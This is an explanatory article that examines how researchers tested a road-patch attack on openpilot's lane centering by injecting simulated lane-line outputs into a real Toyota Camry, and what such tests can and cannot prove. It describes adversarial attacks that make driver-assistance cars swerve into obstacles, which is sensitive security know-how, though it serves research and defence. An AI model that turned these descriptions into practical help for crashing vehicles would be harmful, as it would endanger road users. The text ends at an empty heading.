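# Injecting simulated perception outputs into a real vehicle to test attacks on driver assistance

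## How driver assistance turns an image into steering, and where a test can intervene

Driver-assistance systems steer a car, hold its speed or brake it while a human driver stays responsible for watching the road. They are cyber-physical systems, meaning that their software reads sensors and controls physical machinery. Security researchers want to know whether an outsider can mislead that software through its sensors. A *physical attack* does this by changing the scene or the signals reaching a sensor, such as by placing a pattern on the road. Staging such an attack on a moving car is dangerous, often illegal on public roads, and hard to repeat.

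Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed a road patch that looks like a dirty repair and bends the lane lines a car's software detects. They had no private test track, could not legally or ethically lay the patch on a public road, and were testing software that would not engage below 28 mph (45 km/h). For the real-car part of the study, they therefore drove without the patch and replaced the perception software's output with a recording from a simulator.

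Such a recording is a *trace*, a time-ordered record of a signal. Here the signal is usually made up of *perception outputs*, the data that the perception software passes on, such as lane-line positions or the distance to the car ahead. *Trace injection* means replacing a live signal inside the running system with a trace made elsewhere. How much such a test can prove depends on which parts of the car still work normally while it runs. This is easiest to see by following a single camera frame to the steering wheel.

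### From a camera frame to the steering wheel

The software was openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from comma.ai. It runs on a dashcam-like device that owners add to an ordinary car. Its automated lane centering (ALC) steers the car along the middle of its lane. This section describes the design that Sato and colleagues documented in openpilot versions from around 2019.

Twenty times a second, a neural network receives a front-camera image 512 pixels wide and 256 high, along with 512 numbers carried over from its processing of the previous frame. Lane lines hardly change shape in a twentieth of a second, so information from the previous frame helps steady the current detection. The network outputs three curves, for the left lane line, the right lane line and the car's predicted path. Each curve has a position and an uncertainty at each of 192 points a metre apart, plus one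 overall confidence score, which makes (192 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 1,155 numbers per frame. The software fits a cubic polynomial to each curve, then calculates the desired path by averaging the predicted path with the midline between the two lane lines, giving more weight to the more certain estimate.

The desired path goes to a model predictive controller (MPC), which calculates the steering that would best follow the path over the next stretch of road, given the car's current speed and steering angle. It repeats the calculation whenever new information arrives. In openpilot, that happened once per frame, every 50 milliseconds, and each calculation started from the previous solution. The MPC outputs a desired steering angle.

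A last stage, running 100 times a second, moves the steering toward that angle by at most 0.25° per step and sends its commands over the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), the internal network that links a car's control units. Five steps fit between one frame and the next, so a single frame can shift the steering by at most 1.25°, whatever angle the MPC outputs. A 90° change would take 3.6 seconds.

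Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph, a 1.25° change in steering angle moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame, so one fooled frame is harmless. Errors over many consecutive frames compound, because the steering angle sets how sharply the car turns, the turn builds up a heading error, and the heading error builds up sideways distance. If the angle grows steadily from zero, the sideways distance grows roughly with the cube of time. In the trajectories Sato and colleagues computed for their patch, the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average, or some 18 frames. A test therefore needs a sequence of false readings, each following plausibly from the last.

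comma.ai's current *Safety* page expresses the steering limit through its effect. Following the standards ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the car should need 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move one metre sideways, and the driver must always be able to retake control with the brake pedal or the cancel button. Limits like these come after perception in the chain, so they restrain the car just as much when the lane lines are false as when they are true.

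### What later versions changed

openpilot has since stopped using lane lines to steer. According to *Autonomy*, a retrospective by Harald Schäfer, comma.ai's head of autonomy, the company released an optional model in March 2021 that steered well without being told to stay between the lines, and made this "end-to-end" steering the default in July 2022. From version 0.9.6, the network predicted a desired curvature directly, so the car no longer used the MPC to steer, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.7*. By *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, comma.ai had also removed the MPC from training, according to that version's notes. In *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, a small network trained inside a learned driving simulator chooses the driving actions. Another network still predicts lane lines and road edges, but only for visualization.

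So repeating the 2020 injection on version 0.11 would change what is drawn on the screen but not the steering. To affect the steering, a tester would have to alter the input images or overwrite the predicted action, which is much closer to the final steering command. Speed control has changed less. In version 0.10, the default mode, "Chill", still used a classical rule to follow the car ahead, and 0.11 kept a fallback that uses the detected lead car, so injecting a false distance to that car is still a meaningful test.

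### Which functions openpilot supplies

Lane centering normally runs alongside several other functions, some provided by openpilot and others by the carmaker. The division below follows openpilot's documentation page *Integration with Stock Features*.

| Function | What it does | Who supplies it on a car with openpilot |
|---|---|---|
| Automated lane centering (ALC) | Steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane | openpilot, in place of the carmaker's version |
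| Lane departure warning (LDW) | Warns the driver when the car drifts out of its lane | openpilot, in place of the carmaker's version |
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | Sets speed and following distance | openpilot on some models, the carmaker on others |
| Forward collision warning (FCW) | Warns the driver of a likely collision ahead | The carmaker; openpilot adds its own on models where it can run ACC |
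| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent | The carmaker |

The functions that openpilot controls vary by car. On the 2019 Toyota Camry that Sato and colleagues used for their injection, openpilot supplied ALC, LDW and ACC, while the Camry's own equipment supplied AEB and FCW. According to comma.ai's list of *Supported Cars*, openpilot handles cruise control on the 2016–18 Honda Civic, but Honda's own system handles it on the 2023–25 Accord. Injecting a trace of false distances into openpilot could therefore change the Civic's speed but should not affect the Accord's.

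*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate chain for ACC. Software estimates the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, either from the camera alone or from camera and radar together. A planner turns these estimates into a desired speed, and a controller turns that into throttle or braking. ACC therefore uses two numbers from perception, while lane centering needs whole curves. Many cars also base AEB on camera and radar together, and a carmaker's AEB does not use readings from the device that runs openpilot. Overwriting openpilot's lane lines corrupts the input to both its steering and its lane departure warning, but gives no false input to the carmaker's own sensors.

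### The places where a tester can cut in

An *injection point* is the place in the chain from scene to wheels where the tester overwrites the signal. There are five obvious candidates. The later the injection point, the less of the car's own processing the test exercises.

| Injection point | What the tester replaces | What stays real |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Part of the road or its surroundings, for example by laying a patch | The sensor, all of the software and the car |
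| Sensor signal | The light or radio waves that reach the sensor, for example with a screen in front of the camera | The sensor's own electronics, all of the software and the car |
| Image pixels | The scene, the lens and the camera's processing | The neural network, everything after it and the car |
| Perception outputs | All of the above, and the network's verdict on the image | Path planning, steering control and its limits, and the car |
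| Control commands | Every decision the driving software makes | Any checks further down the line, the motors that turn the wheels, and the car |

The last column assumes a real car on a real road. Many studies also simulate these, using *software-in-the-loop simulation*, in which the real driving software controls a simulated car on a simulated road.

Sato and colleagues intervened at three of these points in one study. They intervened in the scene by printing a road and a patch on paper at 1:12 scale and placing openpilot's actual camera device, which stayed still, in front of them. For their simulations, they changed openpilot to accept rendered frames instead of the camera's. On the Camry, they injected lane lines that were not on the road at the end of lane detection, so the calculation of the desired path, the MPC, the steering limits and the car itself all operated normally on the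 false input.

The later in the chain a test intervenes, the more it skips that might have affected the result. Openpilot's camera adjusts its exposure automatically, which made the images in the paper-road tests look much alike in all but the two darkest of twelve lighting conditions. Rendered frames skip that adjustment. Injecting lane lines also skips the network and its memory of earlier frames. Simulation can change the timing too. The simulator was too slow to keep up with a control loop running 100 times a second, so the researchers switched off the loop's timer and called five control steps for every frame, which preserved the order of events but not their real timing.

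The injection point may also affect whether the driver or a safety system intervenes. Zhou and colleagues limited their cruise-control attacks to camera images partly because they expected emergency braking or the driver to catch direct changes to the network's or controller's outputs more easily or sooner. Unless the tester restricts them, injected values can include outputs that no camera image would cause the network to produce.

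### A stand-in for an attack, or the attack itself

Two studies can overwrite the same signal in the same program for different purposes. In the dirty-road study, the imagined attacker never touches the car's software, but lays a patch on the road that is supposed to make the network produce wrong lane lines. The researchers wrote wrong lane lines into openpilot themselves as a stand-in for the patch, so they need to argue that a real patch would have produced those lines in that car at that moment.

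*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker with malicious software running in the car, which alters the acceleration, braking and steering commands as they leave the driver assistance system. Researchers who alter those commands in an experiment are carrying out the attack itself, so that step involves no approximation. One can still doubt whether an attacker would get such access, but that doubt doesn't affect whether the injected signal is the right one.

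Other parts of such an experiment can be approximate. This one ran in a simulator, without the interface hardware that checks openpilot's commands in a real car, so the researchers kept the attacker's false commands within the limits that hardware would have enforced.

In the 2025 cruise-control study, Zhou and colleagues altered live camera frames. They list several ways an attacker might do this: malicious software in the driving system, wireless access to the car's network, or a physical display on the back of the vehicle ahead. They implemented the attack as malicious software, so the results are direct evidence about an attacker with that access, whose altered frames would reach the neural network exactly as they did in the test. The results apply to an attacker with a display only if the display can produce the same frames in the camera, because its light has to cross the gap between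 two moving cars and pass through a lens before it becomes pixels.

### Closed loops and fixed recordings

When a car steers, its view of the road changes. Sato and colleagues give the example of an attack that shifts the detected lane to the right. The car steers right, the next frames show more of the road on that side, and the patch appears at a different angle. A run is a *closed loop* when the car's movement changes what it perceives next. Ordinary driving is a closed loop, and so is a simulation that redraws the scene after every steering command.

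*Open-loop replay* means feeding in a fixed recording that does not change with the car's movement. Frame 40 of the trace arrives two seconds after the start whether the car has drifted half a metre or not at all. The trace for the Camry came from a closed-loop simulation at the same driving speed, so it included the simulated car's reactions to its own drift, but it stayed fixed when replayed in the real car.

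The MPC still received some feedback from the real Camry, because it takes the current speed and steering angle as inputs alongside the desired path. If the steering lagged behind what the simulated car had done, the controller could detect the lag and command more steering. But the injected lane lines gave it no information about the Camry's actual position in its lane.

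## The dirty road patch test on a Toyota Camry

Sato and colleagues' patch had worked every time in simulation before they tested it on a real car. But the simulated car had no lane departure warning, adaptive cruise control, forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking. Drivers commonly use these features together with lane centering, and emergency braking in particular might stop a car that is steering toward a barrier. According to the slides for their conference talk, Sato and colleagues tested a real car, which comes with its own driver assistance features, to find out whether such features can prevent the crash.

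The car was a 2019 Toyota Camry running openpilot. *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, a February 2021 workshop paper by Sato, Shen and colleagues, describes the test as progress on a known weakness of their earlier work, the lack of evidence from real vehicles. Sato and colleagues then included the test in the full study, published at the USENIX Security Symposium that August.

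### The simulation that produced the trace

The false lane lines came from LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unity game engine, which models the car's motion and the contact between tires and road. LGSVL did not support openpilot, so Sato and colleagues wrote software to connect the two. Each steering command acted on the simulated car for a hundredth of a simulated second. Openpilot only steered, and a simple separate controller held the speed steady in place of openpilot's cruise control.

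The researchers adjusted the patch's colors to account for the difference between what a printer produces and what a camera records, then placed the patch on the simulated road. The patch was 5.4 metres wide and 70 metres long, nearly six times the full-scale length of the one in their scale-model test. They tried it on two roads.

| | Highway | Local road |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 2.7 m |
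| Speed | 65 mph (105 km/h) | 45 mph (72 km/h) |
| Obstacle | Concrete barrier on the left | Truck in the opposite lane |
| Largest sideways deviation, on average | 0.76 m | 0.55 m |
| Time until the attack succeeded, on average | 0.97 s | 1.36 s |

On each road the car started from 18 positions, either 50 or 100 metres from the patch and at nine places across the lane. Openpilot first steered back toward the middle of the lane. Then the patch took effect, and the car swerved left into the barrier or the truck. This happened in every run. Without the patch, the car's largest deviation averaged no more than 1.8 centimetres. (The researchers describe ten runs from each position, which would make 180 per road, but their results table counts 100.)

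The trace for the Camry test came from the same simulation environment, but at 28 mph (45 km/h) rather than either of these speeds. Sato and colleagues confirm this on their project website, but they report no simulation results at 28 mph. If the steering angle grows at a steady rate, the sideways distance is proportional to the square of the car's speed times the cube of the time. By a rough calculation, a car at 28 mph therefore needs about 1.4 times as long as one at 45 mph to drift equally far, which would increase the local road's 1.36 seconds to nearly 1.9. That is still less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers take as a driver's average reaction time, but the margin falls from about 1.1 seconds to 0.6.

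### From the simulator to the road

Sato and colleagues injected the trace by editing openpilot's source code. At the end of the lane-detection step, the modified program replaced the neural network's live outputs with a sequence of attacked outputs from the simulation.

Openpilot also steers by the network's predicted path, so if a tester replaced only the lane lines on a clean road, the live path prediction would pull the car back toward its lane. The researchers say they replaced the model's outputs but don't list which ones, which most naturally means they replaced all of them.

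The researchers did not lay a patch on the road because they thought their scale-model test had already validated the step from a printed patch to the lane-detection output. Sticking a patch down and cleaning it off would also have meant blocking the road, which could have affected other drivers.

The site was a rarely used dead-end road with a double yellow line, which drivers could use only to make a U-turn. The researchers placed cardboard boxes just outside the Camry's lane to stand in for a roadside barrier or an oncoming vehicle. They put the boxes out only when no other car was in sight at the entrance to the road, and removed them as soon as the Camry had passed. In the workshop paper, Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes were smaller than the objects in the crash tests they took as a model, but say an attacker could put heavy weights inside. This addresses how much damage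 a box could do, but not how well the car's sensors could detect it.

They drove in daylight at about 28 mph, ten times with the injected trace and ten times without. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. In the ten normal runs it never touched them.

Sato and colleagues attribute the mix of frontal and side collisions to randomness in the car's control and to differences in when openpilot engaged and when the attack began. The timing differences alone could explain the mix. At 28 mph a car covers 12.5 metres a second, so starting the trace a tenth of a second late moves the swerve 1.25 metres further down the road relative to the boxes. A car that would have hit them head-on may then hit them with its side, or the reverse.

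A collision is also a coarse measurement. For the simulation, the researchers report how far the car moved sideways and how long the attack took. For the Camry, they report only whether it hit the boxes and which part of the car hit them. Neither paper gives the Camry's sideways movement, the time it took to leave the lane, or the gap between the lane and the boxes. The researchers posted videos of the runs, but their published figures aren't enough to compare the Camry's path with that of the simulated car that produced the trace. A hit shows that the Camry moved far enough to reach a box, but not how closely it followed the simulated path.

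### What the warnings and brakes did

Lane departure warning did not trigger in any of the ten attacked runs. Sato and colleagues attribute this to the lane-detection module that the warning shares with the steering, so the result was predictable from openpilot's design. A real patch would also prevent the warning if it produced the same lane lines.

ACC took no action either, because it detected no vehicle ahead. The runs therefore show little about whether ACC could help in traffic, where it might brake for a slower car.

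Toyota's own forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. At 28 mph, that is less than six metres from the boxes. The researchers compare this with a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds and conclude that the warning came far too late for a driver to use.

They do not say whether the five runs with a warning were the five frontal collisions, and the totals do not settle it. If they were, the system warned, however late, before every frontal collision and missed only the boxes that the car hit with its side. If some warnings came before side collisions, the system missed some obstacles directly in front of the car.

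Automatic emergency braking (AEB) never activated. The driver of this Camry can only switch FCW and AEB on or off together, so the five warnings are good evidence that AEB was on. As a possible explanation, the researchers cite the owner's manual, which describes AEB as acting only when a collision is extremely likely. They suggest that Toyota's caution prevents sudden braking for no reason in ordinary driving, but also causes the system to miss crashes like these.

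Sato and colleagues add that this result fits a reported 60% failure rate for AEB in popular cars. The title of the article they cite for that figure shows that it is about pedestrians, so it only loosely supports a claim about boxes beside a lane. They also describe the result as a "100% false negative rate", which is accurate only if the system should have braked in every run. That depends on how well its sensors could detect a cardboard box and how long the box was in the car's path before impact.

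The Camry test examined whether the car's own features would prevent the first collision, and in these ten runs they did not. Even if braking had succeeded, a car stopped in the wrong lane can still be hit by another vehicle, as the researchers noted earlier in the paper.

### Details missing from the published accounts

Both papers omit several details that affect how well the trace suited the Camry. In the published simulations, openpilot ran with the parameters of a Toyota RAV4, a taller car with different steering and dimensions. Parameters such as the wheelbase and the steering ratio (how far the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels) determine how sharply a car turns for a given steering angle. Sato and colleagues do not say whether they changed to the Camry's values before recording the 28 mph trace. If they kept the RAV4's, the changes in the lane lines from frame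 to frame followed the drift of a RAV4. They also do not say which of the two simulated roads they used, and the lanes on those roads differed in width by 90 centimetres.

The version of openpilot in the Camry is also unclear. The simulation used version 0.6.6, while most of the study's other experiments used 0.7.0, from December 2019. The published code, ASGuard-UCI's *DRP-attack*, includes instructions for installing version 0.6.6 and reproducing the simulation and the scale-model test, but not the Camry test.

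The version matters because the neural network changed between releases. When Sato and colleagues tested patches designed for one version against two others, the patches worked 63% of the time on average. If the Camry ran 0.7.0, the trace would contain the 0.6.6 network's outputs for a patch, and the Camry's own network might have produced different ones. The experiment could not have revealed this difference because the injection bypassed the Camry's network.

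The biggest gap concerns the ten normal runs. The researchers write that openpilot drove correctly in the trials without attack, which suggests that it was using live lane detection, but they never say so outright. They may instead have injected a simulated trace with no patch in it.

The papers do not say whether the normal runs used live lane detection or an injected, unattacked trace. If they used live detection, the attacked runs differed from them in two ways. The attacked runs had false lane lines, and those lines came from a fixed recording that did not respond to the car's position. Without correction from the road, a Camry might drift somewhat even if the recording showed an ordinary lane. Injecting an unattacked trace in the normal runs would have shown how much of the movement came from the replay itself. Replay alone seems unlikely to have sent the car into the boxes ten times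 out of ten on a short stretch of road, given that the false lines came from a simulated swerve, but live normal runs cannot measure how much it contributed.

### Why the researchers did not test the whole attack

The largest limitation is that Sato and colleagues never performed the complete attack, from a patch on the road to a moving car, with a real vehicle. They acknowledge in the full paper that their set-ups therefore still leave a gap to real-world attacks. On the project website, they answer "No" to the question of whether they had confirmed the attack's end-to-end effectiveness with a real vehicle.

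The abstract is easier to misread. In it, Sato and colleagues report that the attack led to a collision every time, even with safety features such as AEB present. That claim combines results from two sets of drives, since no single run had both a patch and safety features. The patch appeared only in the simulated drives, which lacked the safety features present in the Camry.

The researchers did not run a full test because they had no private track and the 28 mph minimum speed made it too dangerous. They hoped to solve both problems in later work.

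The minimum speed seems to have been specific to the researchers' car. According to comma.ai's code documentation for Toyota models, *selfdrive.car.toyota package*, the 28 mph threshold applies to the four-cylinder L, LE and SE versions of the Camry, which lack cruise control that works at all speeds. A Camry with that feature might have allowed a slower and safer test, though the researchers would still have needed somewhere to put the patch.

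## The argument for injecting outputs instead of staging the attack

Sato and colleagues relied on two partial tests instead of the complete attack. Their scale model showed that a printed patch makes openpilot detect bent lane lines, and the Camry runs showed that bent lane lines make a car hit an obstacle. Together, the tests seem to show that a printed patch makes a car hit an obstacle.

The second test is needed because fooling a network often has no effect on the car. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, cites an estimate that an attack could fool a camera's object detector 98% of the time and still not affect the software that tracks objects from frame to frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports closed-loop tests of representative earlier attacks that hide objects from a detector. None led to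 a collision or a traffic violation.

A chain of this kind can break at a step that seems sound in theory. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attack on trajectory prediction that relies on small errors in the perceived position of a parked car growing into large errors in its predicted path. But Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, makes no prediction for an object that isn't moving, so the error goes no further.

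### The argument in symbols

A car under lane centering repeats three steps for every camera frame. If *t* is the number of the frame, they are:

- yₜ = P(scene, sₜ, a)
- uₜ = C(yₜ, sₜ)
- sₜ₊₁ = V(sₜ, uₜ)

P is perception, the camera and neural network together. It turns the scene, the car's state sₜ and the attack *a* into the perception output yₜ. The state includes the car's position, heading, speed and steering angle, and any data the software stores from earlier frames. C is control, which includes the path planning, the MPC and the steering limits, and turns yₜ and sₜ into commands uₜ. V is the vehicle, whose response to those commands gives its state at the next frame. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes camera-guided systems in nearly the same way, but separates the sensor from the network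 and adds a random term for the surroundings.

In an injected run, the tester replaces the first line with yₜ = rₜ, where rₜ is frame *t* of the recorded trace. This removes both the attack and P from the equations, because they appeared only in that line.

The injected run can still reproduce the attacked one. Suppose both runs start from the same state and r₀ is exactly what the network would have output with a patch on the road. Control then receives the same inputs and issues the same commands in both, so the car reaches the same next state. If r₁ is also right, the same reasoning applies to the next frame, and so on until the crash.

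### What has to be true

The argument depends on three premises. The *production premise* is that the physical attack produces the injected outputs, meaning that a real patch, captured by a real camera, makes the network output the lane lines in the trace.

The *transfer premise* is that a trace of perception outputs from a simulated run matches what the Camry would perceive in its own run. This can fail because the trace stays fixed even if the Camry drifts differently from the simulated car.

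The *containment premise* is that the attack affects the car only through the signal that the tester replaced. In the equations, *a* appears only in P. A real patch could violate this premise by giving the tires less grip than asphalt does, in which case V would also depend on *a*. The Camry's emergency braking is a more serious concern because it relies on Toyota's own sensors. If their readings are zₜ = Q(scene, sₜ, a), control becomes uₜ = C(yₜ, zₜ, sₜ). In the injected runs, zₜ came from a road without a patch. The inference holds only if a patch would not have changed those readings, or would have changed them in ways that don't affect C's output.

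The trace doesn't have to match the real outputs in every detail. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) makes this point about replacing a camera with a learned model. The camera's images affect the rest of the loop only through the controller, so the model has to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. Similarly, an error in lane width may hardly affect the steering, because moving both lane lines outward by the same distance leaves the midline where it was. The error could still affect lane departure warning, which depends on how close the car is to the lines.

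A tester who doesn't know the exact outputs could work with a range of them. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) explains that a proof of safety can use such a range if it always contains the real output. The set of possible runs then includes the real run, so if every run in the set is safe, the real one is too. For an attack, one crash shows only that some trace in the range causes a crash. To conclude that the real attack would do so, a tester needs every plausible trace to end in a crash, or at least a large and varied sample of them, but Sato and colleagues describe injecting a single trace.

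The two tests also have to cover the same outputs. Peper and colleagues explain that in *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which engineers use to verify a system piece by piece, two components can be combined if what the first guarantees satisfies what the second assumes. In the scale-model test, Sato and colleagues measured the steering angle that openpilot computed while its camera stood still. In the Camry test, they assumed a whole sequence of lane lines as recorded from a moving car. The first result makes that assumption more believable but doesn't guarantee it.

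### Two conclusions from the same ten collisions

An injection test can support the conclusion that if an attack fools perception in this way, the car's other features do not prevent a collision. It can also serve as evidence for the unconditional conclusion that this physical attack causes collisions.

The conditional conclusion doesn't depend on whether any patch could produce the trace, because the tester meets the condition by injecting the trace directly. But if the condition refers to an attack, containment still matters, because the Camry runs match a patch attack on the network only if the patch has no effect on Toyota's sensors. The runs directly match a case where an internal fault makes the network misread a clean road.

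Some researchers want to know only what would happen if a car's perception were wrong. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search for perception errors that score well on standard accuracy measures but still make a simulated car break driving rules. Such errors are a useful warning to anyone who relies on those measures, even if no attacker can cause them. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated safety mechanisms to see which help once an attack on perception is under way. They found that timely intervention matters, but that the mechanisms can conflict.

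In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues make the most explicit case for injecting at this point in the chain. They simulated an automated car crossing an intersection 18,356 times, and in 9,661 of them they applied one of six kinds of false perception to the information reaching its control software. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions, angular errors and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Errors proportional to distance brought the car closer to other traffic but did not significantly increase collisions. The researchers did not model how sensors and networks fail, so that their results would apply whatever the cause, but they say the injected errors should still be ones that a known or plausible fault could produce.

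This independence from the cause is an advantage. Even if dirty patches were shown not to work on real roads, the Camry result would still be evidence of how the car responds to those lane lines.

In the abstract of the 2021 paper, however, Sato and colleagues state the conclusion without conditions. They name trace injection as one of their methods, then report that "our attack can cause a 100% collision rate in different scenarios". They attribute the collisions to the attack, although the Camry was fed a recording. A reader who knows what trace injection is can work this out from the preceding sentence. This is harder in the closing section, where they mention only "simulation and a real vehicle" before repeating the claim.

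A conditional version of the claim would be that when openpilot received lane lines recorded in a simulated attack, the Camry hit the boxes in all ten runs and AEB never activated. This is less striking, but the experiment supports it without relying on the scale model. The 2022 *SoK* is similarly cautious, listing the study among those that tested a whole driving system in simulation, not among those that used a real vehicle.

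### Why researchers accept the shortcut

The practical case for injection is strong. Putting stickers or graffiti on a public traffic lane is illegal, according to Sato and colleagues, who cite the California Penal Code. A patch also stays on the road, where it can affect other drivers, while an injected trace affects only the test car and ends when the tester stops it.

Injection makes the test safer mostly for other people on the road. The swerve is no gentler. The Camry still swerved into the boxes at 28 mph, and that speed was one reason for not testing with a real patch.

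Injecting a trace into a real car is a compromise between simulation and real-vehicle testing. The 2022 *SoK* rates real-vehicle tests above simulation for fidelity, but below it for cost, safety, flexibility, speed and reproducibility. The cost varies by car. The same survey puts a self-driving research vehicle at about $250,000, before the expense of a test site and months of engineering. An ordinary Camry with an openpilot device costs far less.

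Replacing outputs can also avoid the need for realistic artificial images. Simulated camera images take a lot of computing to produce, and perception software often transfers badly between synthetic and real data. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) replaced the sensors and perception software in a simulator with a statistical model of their errors. *PEM* cites an earlier argument that photorealism is unnecessary as long as the errors reaching the driving software have the same distribution as the real ones. This condition restates the production premise in statistical terms. The Camry trace doesn't avoid the need for realistic images, however, because it is a recording of a network's response to rendered ones.

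Injection also makes tests repeatable. Researchers can feed the same trace into the car ten times, while a physical patch would look different with every change of light or approach. A real attacker has to cope with that variation, so removing it makes the test cleaner but may also overstate the attack's reliability.

The best scientific reason for injecting outputs is that it isolates one step of the attack. If a car drove over a real patch and stayed in its lane, the researchers might not know whether the patch had failed to bend the detected lane lines or the car had stayed in its lane despite the bent lines. Injecting bent lines directly shows how the car responds to them. The 2022 *SoK* describes this kind of isolation as a general difficulty in studying planning software, and suggests that sending false messages straight to that software is perhaps the most direct solution. It also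 notes that these messages don't have to be physically realistic. That is convenient for studying the planner, but a problem if the messages are standing in for a patch.

### A defence that could never fire

A perfect patch detector would inspect every raw camera image for suspicious patterns and disengage the steering whenever it found one. Even with such a detector, the Camry would have hit the boxes in all ten injected runs, because the camera would have shown a clean road and the detector would correctly have done nothing. The injected runs therefore could not have distinguished a perfect detector from one that never worked.

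Injecting outputs cannot test any defence upstream of the injection point. Once the tester sets yₜ = rₜ, P no longer influences the car, so the experiment gives the same result whether a defence in P is perfect or useless.

In their workshop paper, Sato and colleagues planned one such defence, a system that would detect cracks or dirty patterns and warn the driver at least 2.5 seconds before the danger, or about 31 metres at 28 mph. *AD²* (2026) proposes another, a low-latency detector for attacks on the cameras of self-driving systems. To evaluate either one, a tester would have to give it attacked images.

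Sato and colleagues tested five existing defences that alter the image before it reaches the network, such as by compressing or blurring it. They used recorded road images with the attack patch added digitally. At settings mild enough for openpilot to drive correctly in every scenario without an attack, the attack still succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. Injection at the lane-line output could not have shown that these defences fail, because it bypasses the image and would make even a working filter look useless.

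Zhang and colleagues sort defences by where in the chain they act. The same sorting shows which defences lane-line injection can test.

| Defence | Can lane-line injection test it? |
|---|---|
| Filtering the sensor signal or the image | No, it acts before the injection point |
| Training the network to resist attacks | No, the tester discards the network's output |
| Checking that lane lines change smoothly between frames | Yes, if the check reads the injected lines and the trace is realistic |
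| Comparing lane lines with a stored map | Yes, if the comparison uses the injected lines |
| Comparing lane lines with the camera image | Not reliably, because the image shows a road without a patch |
| Limiting or monitoring steering commands | Yes, it acts after the injection point |

Injecting outputs could make a defence that compares them with the camera image look better than it is. Bent lane lines on a visibly clean road might set off an alarm that a real patch would not, since the patch would also change the image.

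The Camry runs also couldn't test whether a driver would notice a strange patch and take over before the car reached it, because there was no patch on the road. Sato and colleagues studied this separately by showing 100 people a series of still images of a car approaching a patch and asking whether they would take over. Even with the most conspicuous pattern, fewer than 20% chose to do so 2.5 seconds or more before the attack would succeed. However, the participants were looking at pictures of a local road, not sitting in a moving car.

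## Does the physical attack produce the assumed outputs?

The Camry runs are evidence about a real patch only if a real patch would make openpilot output the lane lines that the researchers injected. Sato and colleagues tested whether it would on a printed scale model of a road. They printed a bird's-eye image of a real road on ledger-size sheets, joined the sheets into a long straight road at 1:12 scale, and laid on it a patch printed on an office laser printer. They mounted openpilot's camera device on a tripod to match its position in a Toyota RAV4 driving in a 3.6-metre highway lane.

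### What the scale model measured

The camera stood still, so there was no sideways drift to measure. Instead, the researchers compared the steering angle that openpilot requested in front of the printed patch with the angle their design software had calculated for that position relative to the patch. The calculated angle was 23.4° to the left, and openpilot requested 24.5°, a difference of 4.7%. Without the patch, it requested 0.9° to the right.

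They repeated the test under twelve combinations of studio lamps, ceiling lights and window blinds, from 15 to 1,210 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface). Openpilot requested angles between 23.9° and 24.5° in the ten brightest, but only 20.7° and 20.2° in the two darkest, at 160 and 15 lux. They also moved the camera to 45 positions, at distances equivalent to 5 to 9 metres on a real road and at nine places across the lane, and the requested angle stayed between 23.2° and 26.1°.

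This is good evidence about single frames. The pattern still worked after being printed, lit by room lighting, photographed through a lens and processed by the camera, any of which could have spoiled it. It also worked from more than one viewpoint.

A swerve takes many frames, though. Openpilot limits steering changes to 1.25° per frame, so a car needs about 20 frames, or one second, to reach 24.5°. At the Camry's 28 mph, it covers 12.5 metres in that second, slightly more than the full-scale length of the printed patch. The patch has to keep bending the lane lines throughout that second, while the car turns and the view changes. The 45 positions sample some of those views, but only one at a time. A still camera also feeds the network the same image repeatedly, so the information the network carries over from the previous frame always agrees with the current one. In a moving car, that information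 would come from a slightly different view, and at first from road with no patch on it.

The researchers filmed the lane lines bending on the device's screen as they moved it around the paper road. They published no steering angles for those sequences, and moving a device around a model does not reproduce a car's speed or vibration. Their numerical results for whole sequences come from digital tests, in which they drew patches into images from 80 recorded driving scenarios and adjusted each image to match the car's drift. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of the scenarios.

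The tests also used much less light than a sunny day provides. The brightest setting, 1,210 lux, is typical of a cloudy midday. The researchers' reference table lists 20,000 lux for shade under a clear sky and 120,000 for the brightest sunlight, about a hundred times their maximum. Automatic exposure can compensate for overall brightness, but not for glare or a hard shadow across half the patch. Paper may also reflect sunlight differently from a patch stuck to asphalt.

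The printed patch was also shorter, representing only 12 metres of road, against 70 in the simulator. In the digital tests, 12-metre patches succeeded only 66% of the time and 36-metre patches every time. A 70-metre patch at 1:12 scale would have needed nearly six metres of paper, and Sato and colleagues do not report printing one.

### Measuring perception first and simulating the car

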